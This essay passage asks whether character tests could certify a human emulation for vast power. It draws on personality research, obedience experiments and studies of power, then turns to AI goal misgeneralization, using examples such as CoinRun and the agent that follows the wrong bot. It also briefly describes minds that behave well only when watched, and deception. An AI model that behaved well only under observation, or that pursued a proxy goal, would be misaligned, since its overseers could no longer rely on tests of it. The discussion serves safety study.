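|---|---|
| One act from one earlier act of the same kind | .40 |
| One act from one earlier act of a different kind | .20 |
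| Average of 50 acts from 50 earlier acts of the same kind | .97 |
| Average of 50 acts from 50 acts of a different kind | .49 |
| One act of a new kind from 50 acts of one familiar kind | .31 |
| One act of a new kind from a very long record of many kinds | .45 |

Averaging a person's conduct over many occasions predicts their average conduct in the same kind of situation almost perfectly, but the correlation with conduct in other kinds cannot exceed .50, however many occasions the testers observe. Fifty clean audits of a treasurer predict the next fifty very well, but their correlation with a single decision of another kind is only .31. Observing more kinds of situation helps more than observing more occasions of one kind, because it averages out the peculiarities of each kind as well as the luck of each occasion.

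But the .45 in the last row holds only if the new kind of situation is a fair draw from the same range as the old ones. A person whose peculiarities about shops, offices and families are small may have a very large one about unchecked power, and nothing in the record would reveal it. The correlations also leave out μₖ, just as a retest correlation leaves out changes in the group's average, so they would not show whether new conditions brought out bad conduct in nearly everyone.

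### Robust, local and mixed traits

In the philosophical debate, Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, observes that when people call someone courageous, they think they can predict how that person will behave in circumstances nobody has yet seen them in. For example, they have never seen Jim on a sinking ship, but if they consider him courageous, they expect him to do his duty there. Doris calls such traits robust because they are supposed to guide behaviour even when the situation discourages it, and he argues that people typically lack them.

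Doris opens with an experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, in which people came out of a telephone booth in a shopping plaza just as a woman dropped a folder of papers. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime in the coin slot helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not. Doris infers that people have many narrow, "local" traits, such as being helpful about dropped papers after a small piece of luck. These traits can be stable for years, but a person who is honest in one setting may be dishonest in the next. A good enough inventory of them would predict a person's conduct well, but only in the situations it covers.

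If this is right, testers could certify an emulation only for a list of situations. But the evidence is less secure than Doris's examples make it look. Christian Miller notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (*Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, 2016) that the dime study had replication problems, though many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. In a well-known laboratory study, 70% of people who were alone went to help a woman who had apparently been hurt in the next room, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Yet at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of 219 recordings of real public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. That result is more encouraging about crowds than about any one person, since on average about sixteen bystanders were present and fewer than four of them intervened.

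Many of Doris's critics answer that virtue was always supposed to be rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought. Doris himself accepts that experiments on ordinary people cannot show that no exceptional person has robust traits. The critics' reply appeals to anyone hoping to certify a candidate for emulation, since the candidate would be chosen for being exceptional. But, as with Socrates's well-ordered soul, testers would still have to recognise such a person, and tell robust honesty from an unusually large collection of local honesties, each limited to one kind of situation.

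Miller's position lies between robust virtue and local traits. He thinks most people have broad traits that are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices, because each combines morally good and bad dispositions. Someone may care sincerely about strangers in trouble and also dread looking foolish. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver attribute much of the failure to help in the experiments to fear of embarrassment. On this account, conduct that looks erratic has stable causes, and testers who understood them could predict it.

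Mischel moved in a similar direction after 1968. He and his colleagues observed children at a summer camp and described each child by a set of if-then patterns. For example, one child would become verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, while another would not. These patterns were stable even though each child's behaviour varied between situations. The children responded to situations as they saw them. Someone who hears criticism at a bowling alley and at the office may respond the same way in both, though an observer would class them as quite different places.

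This is the best reason personality theory gives to hope that the certificate is reliable. Vast power might feel familiar to the emulation, much like being a parent with dependents, even though it looks unprecedented from outside. The emulation would then behave as it usually does in the familiar situation. But testers would have to know in advance how the new situation would feel to the emulation. They also can't observe an if-then pattern until its "if" occurs. For example, a treasurer who is honest only while the auditors keep coming will seem reliably honest until the audits stop.

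Someone with good intentions can also fail to notice that help is needed. Doris discusses an experiment in which people in a hurry were less likely to help someone in need. Apparently some of them never properly noticed that anything was wrong, so they were not suppressing their compassion. An emulation running so fast that humans seemed almost motionless could easily miss signs of distress that the original person would have caught.

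### Obedience on a television set

Stanley Milgram's experiments, begun in the early 1960s, are the most famous case of people behaving differently from how anyone predicted. A scientist told each participant to give another person electric shocks for wrong answers, in rising steps up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the victim was acting. When Milgram asked other people how far they themselves would go, the average answer was around 150 volts, and nobody expected to pass 300. They thought at most 1 or 2% of participants would go to 450 volts, but in one standard version 65% did.

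Small changes to the set-up greatly changed how many participants obeyed. When two people in charge gave contradictory orders, participants stopped almost at once. 92% went all the way after watching someone else do so, compared with 10% after watching others rebel. These results don't show whether personality tests could have identified who would refuse.

*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) examined whether trait scores predicted conduct in an earlier experiment, which had restaged Milgram's study in a Paris television studio as the pilot for a game show. The participants were adults from the general population, and a rigged draw made each of them the "questioner". Another player, secretly an accomplice, sat strapped to a chair out of sight. For each wrong answer, the questioner had to pull a lever to give a shock 20 volts stronger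 than the last, up to 460. Recorded grunts began at 80 volts and turned into screams and pleas to stop, followed by silence after 420 volts. If the questioner hesitated, the host, a weather presenter on French national television, urged them on up to five times.

In the standard condition, 81% of 32 people went to the end. When the host left the stage early, 28% did, though that condition had just seven people. About eight months later, the researchers telephoned participants from the three conditions in which the host had stayed. They presented the call as an opinion poll, and 66 people agreed to rate themselves on 40 adjectives that measure the Big Five traits.

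People who were more agreeable or more conscientious gave stronger shocks, though most people would want both traits in a colleague. Shock strength had a correlation of .26 with agreeableness and .34 with conscientiousness. Its correlations with the other three traits were close to zero. People who placed themselves further to the political right also gave stronger shocks, with a correlation of .32.

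The sample was only sixty-six people, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from .03 to .47 for agreeableness and from .11 to .54 for conscientiousness. Personality was also measured after the experiment, so the study did not test whether trait scores forecast conduct. Bègue and colleagues acknowledge that taking part might have changed people's dispositions, but they think this unlikely after eight months because the traits are so stable. Taking part might more easily have changed how people described themselves. Someone who had shocked a screaming stranger because the rules required it might later find it comforting to think of themselves as dutiful.

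If the finding holds up, it counts against Doris as well as against the certificate. Traits still predicted behavior in a strange and stressful situation, as defenders of personality had maintained. Agreeable people tried to please the host, and conscientious people kept to the rules they had accepted. But those traits no longer went with good conduct, so selecting for them would have made the outcome worse. AI researchers call this the failure of a proxy under new conditions.

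A defender of emulation could reasonably object that obedience is the wrong test, because a very powerful mind would be giving the orders. Studies of powerful people are therefore more relevant than studies of subordinates. But the objection doesn't restore confidence in the trait scores, because before the television experiment, few people choosing a safe person to operate the levers would have counted conscientiousness against a candidate.

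### An unethical request

In the television studio, participants had to keep hurting somebody whose cries they could hear. In a later series of experiments, they only had to write a message. In 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange had an experimenter tell Dutch students that a study was dangerous and ask them to write an enthusiastic message recruiting others for it without revealing the dangers. Of the students, 77% complied. According to Bègue and colleagues, none of the standard personality measures helped distinguish those who obeyed from those who did not.

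The students could also report the experimenter to an ethics committee, and *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) recalculated how each trait correlated with doing so. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but not all were negligible. Emotionality, which includes being fearful and sentimental, correlated at −.25 and openness at .23. Honesty-humility correlated at only .02, compared with .30 in a different study that tested whistleblowing with an economic game. Fischer and colleagues suspect that small samples and differences between the set-ups explain much of the inconsistency. The null result therefore does not establish that personality had no influence, but the students' honesty-humility scores would have been almost useless for predicting which of them would report the experimenter.

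Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, made the same request of Italian students in six conditions of 100 each. The proposed study would keep people in sensory isolation for 72 hours. The experimenter said that earlier volunteers had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations after 24 hours, and that he had not let some of them leave.

| Condition | Refused |
|---|---|
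| Imagined the situation and said what they would do | 86% |
| Two other people in the room refused | 76% |
| Experimenter also demanded attendance at a series of meetings | 59% |
| Had just refused another unethical request | 42% |
| Heard that an earlier student had refused | 26% |
| Faced the request alone, with no such prompt | 21% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows casts doubt on testing an emulation by asking it what it would do with great power. The students who imagined the situation mostly gave moral reasons for refusing. They may have been sincerely mistaken about themselves rather than lying, though the wording of the question may also have hinted that the right answer was to refuse.

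One measure did predict conduct this time. Students who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, which includes submissiveness towards established authority, were more likely to obey. The correlation was equivalent to about .17 across the five conditions with a real request. Having two people in the room who refused had an effect equivalent to a correlation of about .55, and hearing about an absent student who had refused had an effect equivalent to about .06. Funder is therefore right that the situation does not always matter more than the person. But nobody could have known which changes of situation would have large effects without running the experiment, and Bocchiaro and Zimbardo had expected news of the absent student to have more effect than it did.

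### Rescuers, secret agents and winter crews

The strongest evidence that good character can survive a drastic change of conditions comes from people who hid or smuggled Jews under Nazi rule. They had grown up in peacetime and had no practice at this work, and many risked their lives and their families'. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 rescuers and 126 people who had lived under the same occupation but rescued no one. The rescuers more often felt responsible for people outside their own group, and more often remembered parents who had explained rules to them instead of just punishing them.

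In 2005, Elizabeth Midlarsky, Stephanie Fagin Jones and Robin Corley gave personality questionnaires to 80 rescuers and 73 bystanders. Using measures such as empathy, social responsibility and willingness to take risks, they correctly identified more than nine in ten people as rescuers or bystanders. This is far more accurate than Mischel's ceiling would suggest, and the stakes were higher than in any laboratory test.

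Two features of the design make the figure overstate how well personality scores could have forecast who would become a rescuer. The researchers measured personality about half a century after the events, when rescuers had lived for decades knowing what they had done. They also compared groups of roughly equal size, while rescuers were a tiny minority of the population. Suppose a prewar test had correctly classified nine in ten rescuers and nine in ten others, and that one person in 1,000 would become a rescuer. Only about one in 112 of the people it classified as rescuers would have rescued anybody.

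Opportunity also mattered. About two-thirds of the Oliners' rescuers began helping because someone asked them to. Even in terrible times, meeting a frightened person at the door has many familiar elements, so May would have expected ordinary kindness to transfer to it. The rescuers also held very little power. They show that some people keep their principles when doing good becomes dangerous, which is different from keeping them when they could do wrong without risk.

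Organisations that send people into extreme conditions have tried to predict how they will behave. Because these predictions are made beforehand, hindsight can't influence them. The Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime secret service, assessed more than 5,000 candidates. In one exercise, a candidate had to direct two assistants in building a wooden frame, without knowing that they had instructions to obstruct and provoke him. *Assessment of Men* (1948), the staff's own account, compared the ratings with appraisals of the agents' later work. The correlations ranged from about .1 to about .5, depending on where the assessment took place and who appraised the agents.

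Antarctic stations give cleaner data, because winter crews cannot leave and get to know each other very well. In 2000, Lawrence Palinkas, Eric Gunderson and colleagues reported on 657 American men who had wintered there between 1963 and 1974. Background, personality, interpersonal needs and features of the station together accounted for 9 to 17% of the variation in how well the men did (correlations of .30 to .41). Men who scored low on conscientiousness again tended to do better.

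In 1994, Robert Rose, Louis Fogg and colleagues compared the personality scores of several dozen NASA astronauts with ratings by their peers and supervisors, and found modest links. The astronauts had already passed severe selection and differed less than most people do, so these results understate how well the tests could predict performance in the general population. A test that correlates with performance at .30 among people in general would correlate at only about .13 among those who score in its top tenth. An emulation's testers would have the same problem if they tried to choose between several outstanding candidates.

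Together, the selection programmes suggest that forecasts across a large change of conditions can reach a correlation of .3 or .4 when the selectors know the job well. These selectors also had previous crews and agents to learn from. Their forecasts were mostly of competence, calm and getting on with others, in people who remained under orders. None of these figures measures how someone treats others when nobody can object.

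### Choosing the best scorers

A correlation of .30 may sound sufficient if the testers can be very selective. They might search among millions of people and emulate only the one with the best score. To see what this would achieve, suppose that test scores and later conduct both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that they correlate at r. As with retest scores, people with a score of z then average r · z in conduct, with a spread of √(1 − r²) around that level. The chance that such a person behaves worse than the average person is

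Φ(−r · z / √(1 − r²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. The top 1% of scorers are about 2.67 standard deviations above average. With r = .3, their conduct should average 0.80 above the mean, with a spread of 0.95, so roughly one in five of them still behaves worse than the average person. The top 0.01%, one person in ten thousand, average 3.96 on the test but only 1.19 in conduct. About one in nine of them behaves worse than the average person.

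| Group selected | Worse than average if r = .2 | If r = .3 | If r = .4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top 10% of scorers | 36% | 29% | 23% |
| Top 1% | 29% | 20% | 12% |
| Top 0.01% | 21% | 11% | 4% |

Selecting from the top 0.01% of scorers instead of the top 1% helps about as much as raising the correlation between scores and conduct from .3 to .4. Testers with limited money might do better to improve the test than to test more people.

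Selection looks more effective against extremely bad conduct, which is what a certificate mainly has to exclude. With r = .3, someone scoring in the top 0.01% would have about one chance in 8,000 of being among the worst-behaved 1%. This is a good reason to select carefully rather than emulate somebody at random. But the figure assumes that the bell curve holds far out in its tail, where there are hardly any observations even of ordinary conduct.

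It also depends on "worse than average" conduct being tolerable. Suppose the new conditions resemble the television studio, where 81% of people did what they should have refused to do, and the testers' score correlates with refusing at .3. Then 53% of the top 1% of scorers would still continue to the end, as would 37% of the top 0.01%.

All these calculations assume that the correlation between trait scores and good conduct is positive and that the testers already know it. In the television study, higher scores on two admired traits went with worse conduct, and when that happens, stricter selection for those traits makes the outcome worse. The secret service and the Antarctic programme could check their tests against people who had already done the job, as a bank can when it promotes a cashier, but nobody could do that for the first emulation with vast powers.

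## What power does to conduct

Psychologists have tried to forecast the conduct of schoolchildren, secret agents and winter crews, but these people had little power over anybody, and the emulation would have a great deal. Power is one of the few changes in circumstance that psychologists have studied extensively. They disagree about whether it alters a person's character or only reveals it, and how well a test taken beforehand predicts conduct depends on the answer.

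### Three accounts of power

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) defines power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. Power in this sense differs from status (other people's respect), authority (power that comes with an institutional role) and dominance (behaviour aimed at gaining power). An emulation could have enormous power without holding any office or having anyone's respect.

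*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) defines power as "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others", which is easier to turn into an experiment. Experimenters can separately vary the definition's two parts, which are how many people someone's choices affect and how many options that person can choose from.

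The best-known account of what power does is Lord Acton's 1887 remark that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". On this view, power changes character itself. Mead (2018), for example, proposed that gaining power makes people more narcissistic, especially more entitled, and that people with high testosterone are the most susceptible. If power corrupts, even a perfectly accurate test of character could be out of date soon after the emulation receives its powers.

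A different account holds that power reveals character rather than changing it, by removing a person's reasons for hiding it. This is roughly what Glaucon, in Plato's *Republic*, thought a ring of invisibility would do to a just man. On this account, a test taken before someone gains power could mislead, just as a treasurer's clean accounts can mislead if he is honest only because he fears the auditors.

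One account is that power strengthens whatever tendencies someone already has, so a kind person does more good with it and a cruel person more harm. Testing and certifying character beforehand is most useful if this account is right, because a good score would predict even better conduct later. But power would also enlarge faults that were too small for the testers to notice.

### Approach and inhibition

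According to Keltner and colleagues' approach-inhibition theory, the leading theory of how power works, powerful people have more resources and face less interference from others. They therefore pay more attention to rewards, feel better, think more automatically and act with less restraint. People without power depend on others who can punish them, so they watch for threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back.

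In *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) carried out the first meta-analysis of the whole theory, combining 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples with 269,534 participants. They concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was linked more strongly to approach than to inhibition, and it affected behaviour mostly through people's feelings. According to *Why power makes people bolder*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risks and commit sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there".

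Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, give effect sizes for different kinds of behaviour, from a smaller meta-analysis of 245 samples.

| Behaviour | Correlation with power |
|---|---|
| Speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge | .21 |
| Competition, dishonesty, aggression, self-serving acts | .19 |
| Helping and other altruistic acts | −.07 (not significant) |
| Silence, withdrawal, compliance | −.24 |

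These are modest correlations. One of .19 accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people in self-serving and aggressive behaviour.

In the first two rows, power went with more of both good and bad conduct. This fits amplification, but the same pattern would appear if power made everyone bolder regardless of character, so that the same people both spoke up more and cheated more. To show amplification, researchers have to measure a trait first and then find that power widens the gap in conduct between high and low scorers.

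Wei and Jiao also found that feeling powerful matters much more for approach behaviour than being powerful. Felt power accounted for 89% of the variation that power explained, and actual power for 11%. Even rulers of millions can feel besieged, and an emulation might too. When Wei and Jiao controlled for felt power, actual power was associated with slightly more inhibition, but only five papers had examined that link.

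### Helping in public and in private

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) covers only experiments that briefly made people feel powerful and then measured helping, giving or co-operation. Across 106 effects from 48 papers and 14,871 people, there was no significant effect overall, but individual results ranged widely, from a drop of 2.2 standard deviations to a rise of 1.9.

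Much of the spread depended on whether other people could see the act. People who felt powerful helped more in public, by 0.75 standard deviations, and less in private, by 0.37, although the confidence interval for the private effect (−0.76 to 0.02) just includes zero. In Chinese experiments by Yao Qi and colleagues, feeling powerful raised public giving by about half a standard deviation and lowered private giving by about as much.

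The figure for visible acts is less reliable than it looks because it rests on ten effects, four of which seem to come from just two experiments. Zhu and colleagues list those four under a thesis and a journal article that have the same sample sizes and nearly the same title. The other six effects are all positive, between 0.45 and 1.04, but they come from only two papers.

If the pattern is real, an emulation that knows it is being tested would behave better than it does when nobody is watching, so tests would overstate how well it behaves. A powerful emulation might also stop caring what humans think of it. *Actor and partner power are distinct*, a series of studies of people in close and working relationships, found that people attended more to a partner's needs when the partner had more power over them, and nobody would have that kind of power over the emulation.

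### Real money and real followers

Most experiments on power ask participants to recall or imagine having power rather than giving them any. This was the method behind 66 of Zhu and colleagues' 106 effects, and it usually involved writing about a time when the participant controlled someone else. Participants may guess the purpose and act accordingly, and the method does not always work. In the first two of three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, standard exercises like this failed to make people feel noticeably more powerful. *Social and Personal Power* reports no effect on approach behaviour and suggests that a change in the instructions was the cause. Lammers and colleagues found that recalled power affects confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour only when the memory comes easily, which may explain some of the failures.

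Bendahan and colleagues avoided these problems by giving business students in Switzerland real control over other students' pay. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 students to be leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and made a single anonymous decision. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50, which cost the followers a total of 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180.

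In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the design with 149 leaders at another European university. The table gives the share of leaders who took extra money at their followers' expense. Bendahan and colleagues' figures are estimates from their statistical model, and Giurge and colleagues' come from simple counts.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
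|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The additional option made leaders greedier in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. In the second, even the option's effect lost statistical significance when Giurge and colleagues put back 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to keep them anonymous.

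Giurge and colleagues also tested moral reasoning, after the leaders learned how much power they had but before they divided the money. The leaders considered three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and were scored on how much weight they gave to principles like justice and the common good. Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, against an average of about 39. The dilemmas had nothing to do with the money, so this looks more like a change in how people think than a response to temptation. The result gives some support to Acton's view, and is a reason not to rely on a moral reasoning test that the emulation takes before it has any power.

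Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment more closely resembled a lasting role. The students first voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% endorsed taking extra at the followers' expense. The 168 leaders, who knew the result, then each made fifteen decisions in three stages. All began with one follower. Seventy-two leaders, chosen at random, received two more followers in the second stage and access to the very lucrative option in the third. Leaders earned $59 on average.

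Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra, 47% of those with low power never took extra in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated probability that a high-power leader took extra in all five decisions of a stage rose from .20 in the first stage to .25 in the second and .39 in the third. For low-power leaders, it stayed near .14.

The biggest rise came with the new option, which paid three times as much as the old way of taking extra. Someone who wouldn't break their word for 50 points might do it for 150 without having changed at all. In that case power had revealed a price and had not corrupted anybody. Bendahan and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, in which power dulls the discomfort of breaking a norm. In slightly simplified notation, a leader's satisfaction from taking an amount x is

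U(x) = L + l · x − k(p) · max(x − n, 0)

where L is the leader's starting sum, l is the gain from each unit taken, n is the most that the norm allows, and k(p) is the discomfort of each unit beyond it, which falls as power p rises. The leader respects the norm for as long as k(p) is greater than l, and takes as much as possible once it is smaller. If l is 1, a leader whose k has fallen from 3 to 1.1 behaves exactly as before, and a slight further drop changes everything. Testers who watched only conduct would see no decline before the collapse.

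### Whether good character protects

Several weeks before the second experiment, the students had filled in the HEXACO questionnaire, which measures honesty-humility among other traits. Honest leaders were less likely to take extra at the start, but as far as Bendahan and colleagues could tell, power increased their misconduct about as much as everyone else's. As in the television studio, the more conscientious leaders behaved worse, though this result averages over leaders with high and low power and is hard to interpret.

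DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, reached a more encouraging result with a different trait, moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. They attribute the difference to moral awareness, meaning whether people notice that a choice raises a moral issue. Feeling powerful increased this awareness in people with a strong moral identity and reduced it in those with a weak one.

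Other traits also show the pattern that amplification predicts. Giurge and colleagues cite research in which power made people who naturally care about others more considerate. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) found across four studies that power was associated with more corruption among people with an individualist outlook and less among those with a collectivist one. They found the same contrast between British and Chinese samples.

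Someone choosing a candidate for emulation could therefore look for a strong moral identity and hope that power would improve it further. But moral identity is hard to measure because it concerns how people see themselves, and many people who behave badly see themselves as good. The choice also depends on how well moral identity protects against the misuse of power, and a small error in estimating this can have very large consequences.

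### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that conduct depends on a trait and on power in the following way:

conduct = a + b · trait + c · power + d · trait × power

The trait might be moral identity, measured in standard deviations above the average. One unit of power is the amount a leader has in a typical experiment. The number b is the effect of the trait on someone with no power, c is the effect of power on an average person, and d is how much the trait changes the effect of power. If power only corrupts, c is negative and d is zero. If power amplifies the trait, d is positive. If power reveals the trait, the formula may be right, but the testers have entered the wrong value for the trait because they measured it while the person still had reasons to hide it.

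Each unit of power changes conduct by c + d · trait, so power improves conduct only in people whose trait is above −c/d. With c = −0.1 and d = 0.3, the threshold is one-third of a standard deviation above average, and about 37% of people are above it. With the same c and d = 0.05, the threshold is two standard deviations above average, and about 2.3% of people are above it.

A candidate who scores 1.5 is in roughly the top 7%. If a = 0, b = 0.5 and c = −0.1, this person's conduct with no power is 0.75. The table shows how that conduct changes as power grows, for four similar values of d.

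| d | Power 1 | Power 10 | Power 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.50 | −1.75 |
| 0.06 | 0.740 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.755 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 0.95 | 2.75 |

At the level of power that experimenters can create, the four rows are nearly the same. At a hundred times that level, the candidate behaves far worse or far better than before, depending on whether d is 0.06 or 0.07. Errors in measuring the trait also have larger effects. With d = 0.07 and power at 100, a one-unit difference in the trait changes conduct by 7.5 units, so if the test overstates a candidate's score by 0.1, the candidate behaves 0.75 units worse than forecast.

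Psychologists are a long way from estimating d this precisely. If half the participants in an experiment have no power, half have one unit, and conduct otherwise varies by about one unit, the standard error of d is about 2/√n, where n is the number of participants. For 168 people it is 0.15. An experiment of that size could not reliably distinguish a d of 0.3 from one of 0.05. So although Bendahan and colleagues did not find that honesty protects leaders, their result would not refute DeCelles and colleagues even if both groups had studied the same trait. Estimating d to within 0.01 would take about 160,000 participants.

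The straight lines in the model are a bridging assumption. The benefit of a good trait or the damage from power might level off at some point.

### From three followers to eight billion

Going from one follower to three triples a leader's following, and going from three to the world's eight billion people means tripling it nearly twenty more times. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, the first tripling raised the share of greedy leaders from 39% to 61% when there were three options. If every further tripling had the same effect on the scale of their statistical model, greed would be practically certain long before the leader ruled the world. In Giurge and colleagues' experiment, 39% of leaders with one follower were greedy and 36% of those with three, a difference that chance could easily explain. If every further tripling repeated that effect, the share would fall to about 3%. Neither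 forecast deserves any more trust than the one about the girl who would grow to 2.71 metres, and they come from two experiments with almost the same design.

Giurge and colleagues cite work by Michel Handgraaf and others in which more power made people more selfish, but the effect shrank when the other person was completely powerless. Total dependence may prompt a sense of responsibility, as a baby's does. An emulation with absolute power might feel this responsibility towards humans, but it might not if it came to regard them as part of its surroundings.

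The experiments have other limitations. The leaders held power for either one decision or fifteen, and could gain only a few dozen dollars. They knew they would leave the room as ordinary students and might meet the others again. None had time to get used to power or to forget what it was like to be without it.

### What rulers can add

Some rulers have held far greater power for decades. Their conduct seems to support Acton, but rulers are not a random sample of people. Suppose one person in ten is ruthless, and ruthless people are ten times as likely as others to reach the throne. Then 53% of rulers will be ruthless even if power never changes anyone. Selection continues once they are in power, since a ruler who will not crush rivals may lose to one who will. Bendahan and colleagues make the same point about corruption in general, that people who are already corrupt may be the ones who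 seek power.

Because of this bias, the record of rulers is too pessimistic a guide to how an emulation would behave if its makers chose it for its goodness. Many rulers also had reason to be afraid. Some of the worst massacres and purges began as attempts to prevent a coup or a rebellion, and a mind with backups and no rivals would have less reason for that kind of violence.

Researchers can partly get round the selection problem by comparing people who gained power by chance with people who missed it by chance. Enemark (2016) recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an election and had them play games that measure reciprocity, the habit of returning favours. The winners reciprocated more. Because chance largely decides very close elections, holding real power probably caused this change in conduct. The change isn't clearly a moral improvement or a decline, since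 corrupt deals need reciprocity as much as honest bargains do.

The timing of some leaders' deaths is also a matter of chance. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who had died in office from illness or accident, and found that their countries' economic growth often changed afterwards. The effect was strongest under autocrats. This fits the idea that a leader's own qualities matter more when fewer people can interfere, though growth measures competence more than goodness.

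Hereditary rulers come closest to people who receive great power without having sought it, and some of them behaved well for years before they behaved badly. Nero became emperor of Rome at sixteen, and later Roman writers praised the opening years of his reign. In the fifth year he had his mother killed. Power may have changed him, or he may have been outgrowing the tutors and officials who had restrained the character he already had. Historians can't tell which, even with the whole reign on record, and their sources were mostly hostile to him.

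### Nobody has ruled everyone

No human being has ever controlled all of humanity. On one reading, this is because nobody has been able to, so it gives almost no evidence of what people would do if they could. Conquerors stopped where their armies, supplies and lifespans gave out, and there is little sign that scruples stopped them sooner.

On the other reading, ordinary knowledge of people still justifies some confidence that very few would choose human extinction, even if they had the power to bring it about. Almost everyone has family and friends whom they would not want to see die. People who like power usually like admiration too, and a ruler who destroyed humanity would have nobody left to admire him. Extra wealth also adds less comfort the more someone has, so most people who had plenty would have little reason to run terrible risks for more.

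The second reading is convincing about deliberate extinction, at least for a mind still much like an ordinary person's, but much less convincing about domination. Many people might keep control of the world if they could do so safely, and might sincerely believe that everyone was better off for it. Some reasons for confidence would also weaken for an emulation. With a million copies, it would have company and admirers without humans, and after a few subjective centuries the family and friends it once wanted to protect might be a distant memory.

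## Goal misgeneralization and its human counterpart

Experiments on power can show that people's conduct changes, but they don't explain why someone with a good record might go wrong in new conditions while staying just as intelligent and well organised. AI researchers have produced this kind of failure on purpose, because they can train a system from scratch, change one feature of its surroundings and watch what it does. They call it goal misgeneralization, which means that a learned system stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

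### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain results, and gradually adjusts to earn more. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the environment changes and the agent still acts competently but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing an objective other than the one the programmers rewarded.

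*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes a goal to a system if the system's behaviour fits the pursuit of that goal, whether or not it has anything like a desire. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new environment, perhaps after a little extra training; otherwise, the system has lost a capability.

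One of their experiments produced both failures. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and lost points at one sphere after another, even though it could see its losses. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made its score worse. Similarly, overseers would probably soon notice an emulation whose reasoning broke down at high speed, but one that reasoned well while pursuing the wrong goal could do much more harm.

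Langosco and colleagues made the distinction measurable by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One treats the agent as seeking some goal R, and the other treats it as a device following a fixed routine d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) · η(d)

The sums run over all possible goals and routines, and η is how plausible each one was beforehand. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and p_agt is larger on average than p_dev. In a small grid world, this method assigned a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking to an agent that walked to where its target used to be, and 7% to an agent that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds, and nobody could carry it out for a person.

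Deception is a different problem. A deceptive mind behaves well because it knows somebody is watching, but the agent that followed the wrong bot was hiding nothing. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, also point out that a system can behave badly after a distribution shift without having deceived anyone. An honest candidate for emulation could therefore promise to use its power well, mean it, and later break the promise, and even a perfect lie detector would not help predict this.

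### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level, and no points for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

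The programmers had correctly rewarded only getting the coin, but during training, going right required the same moves and was apparently easier to learn. Going right was a proxy, something that matches the intended goal in familiar conditions but can differ from it elsewhere.

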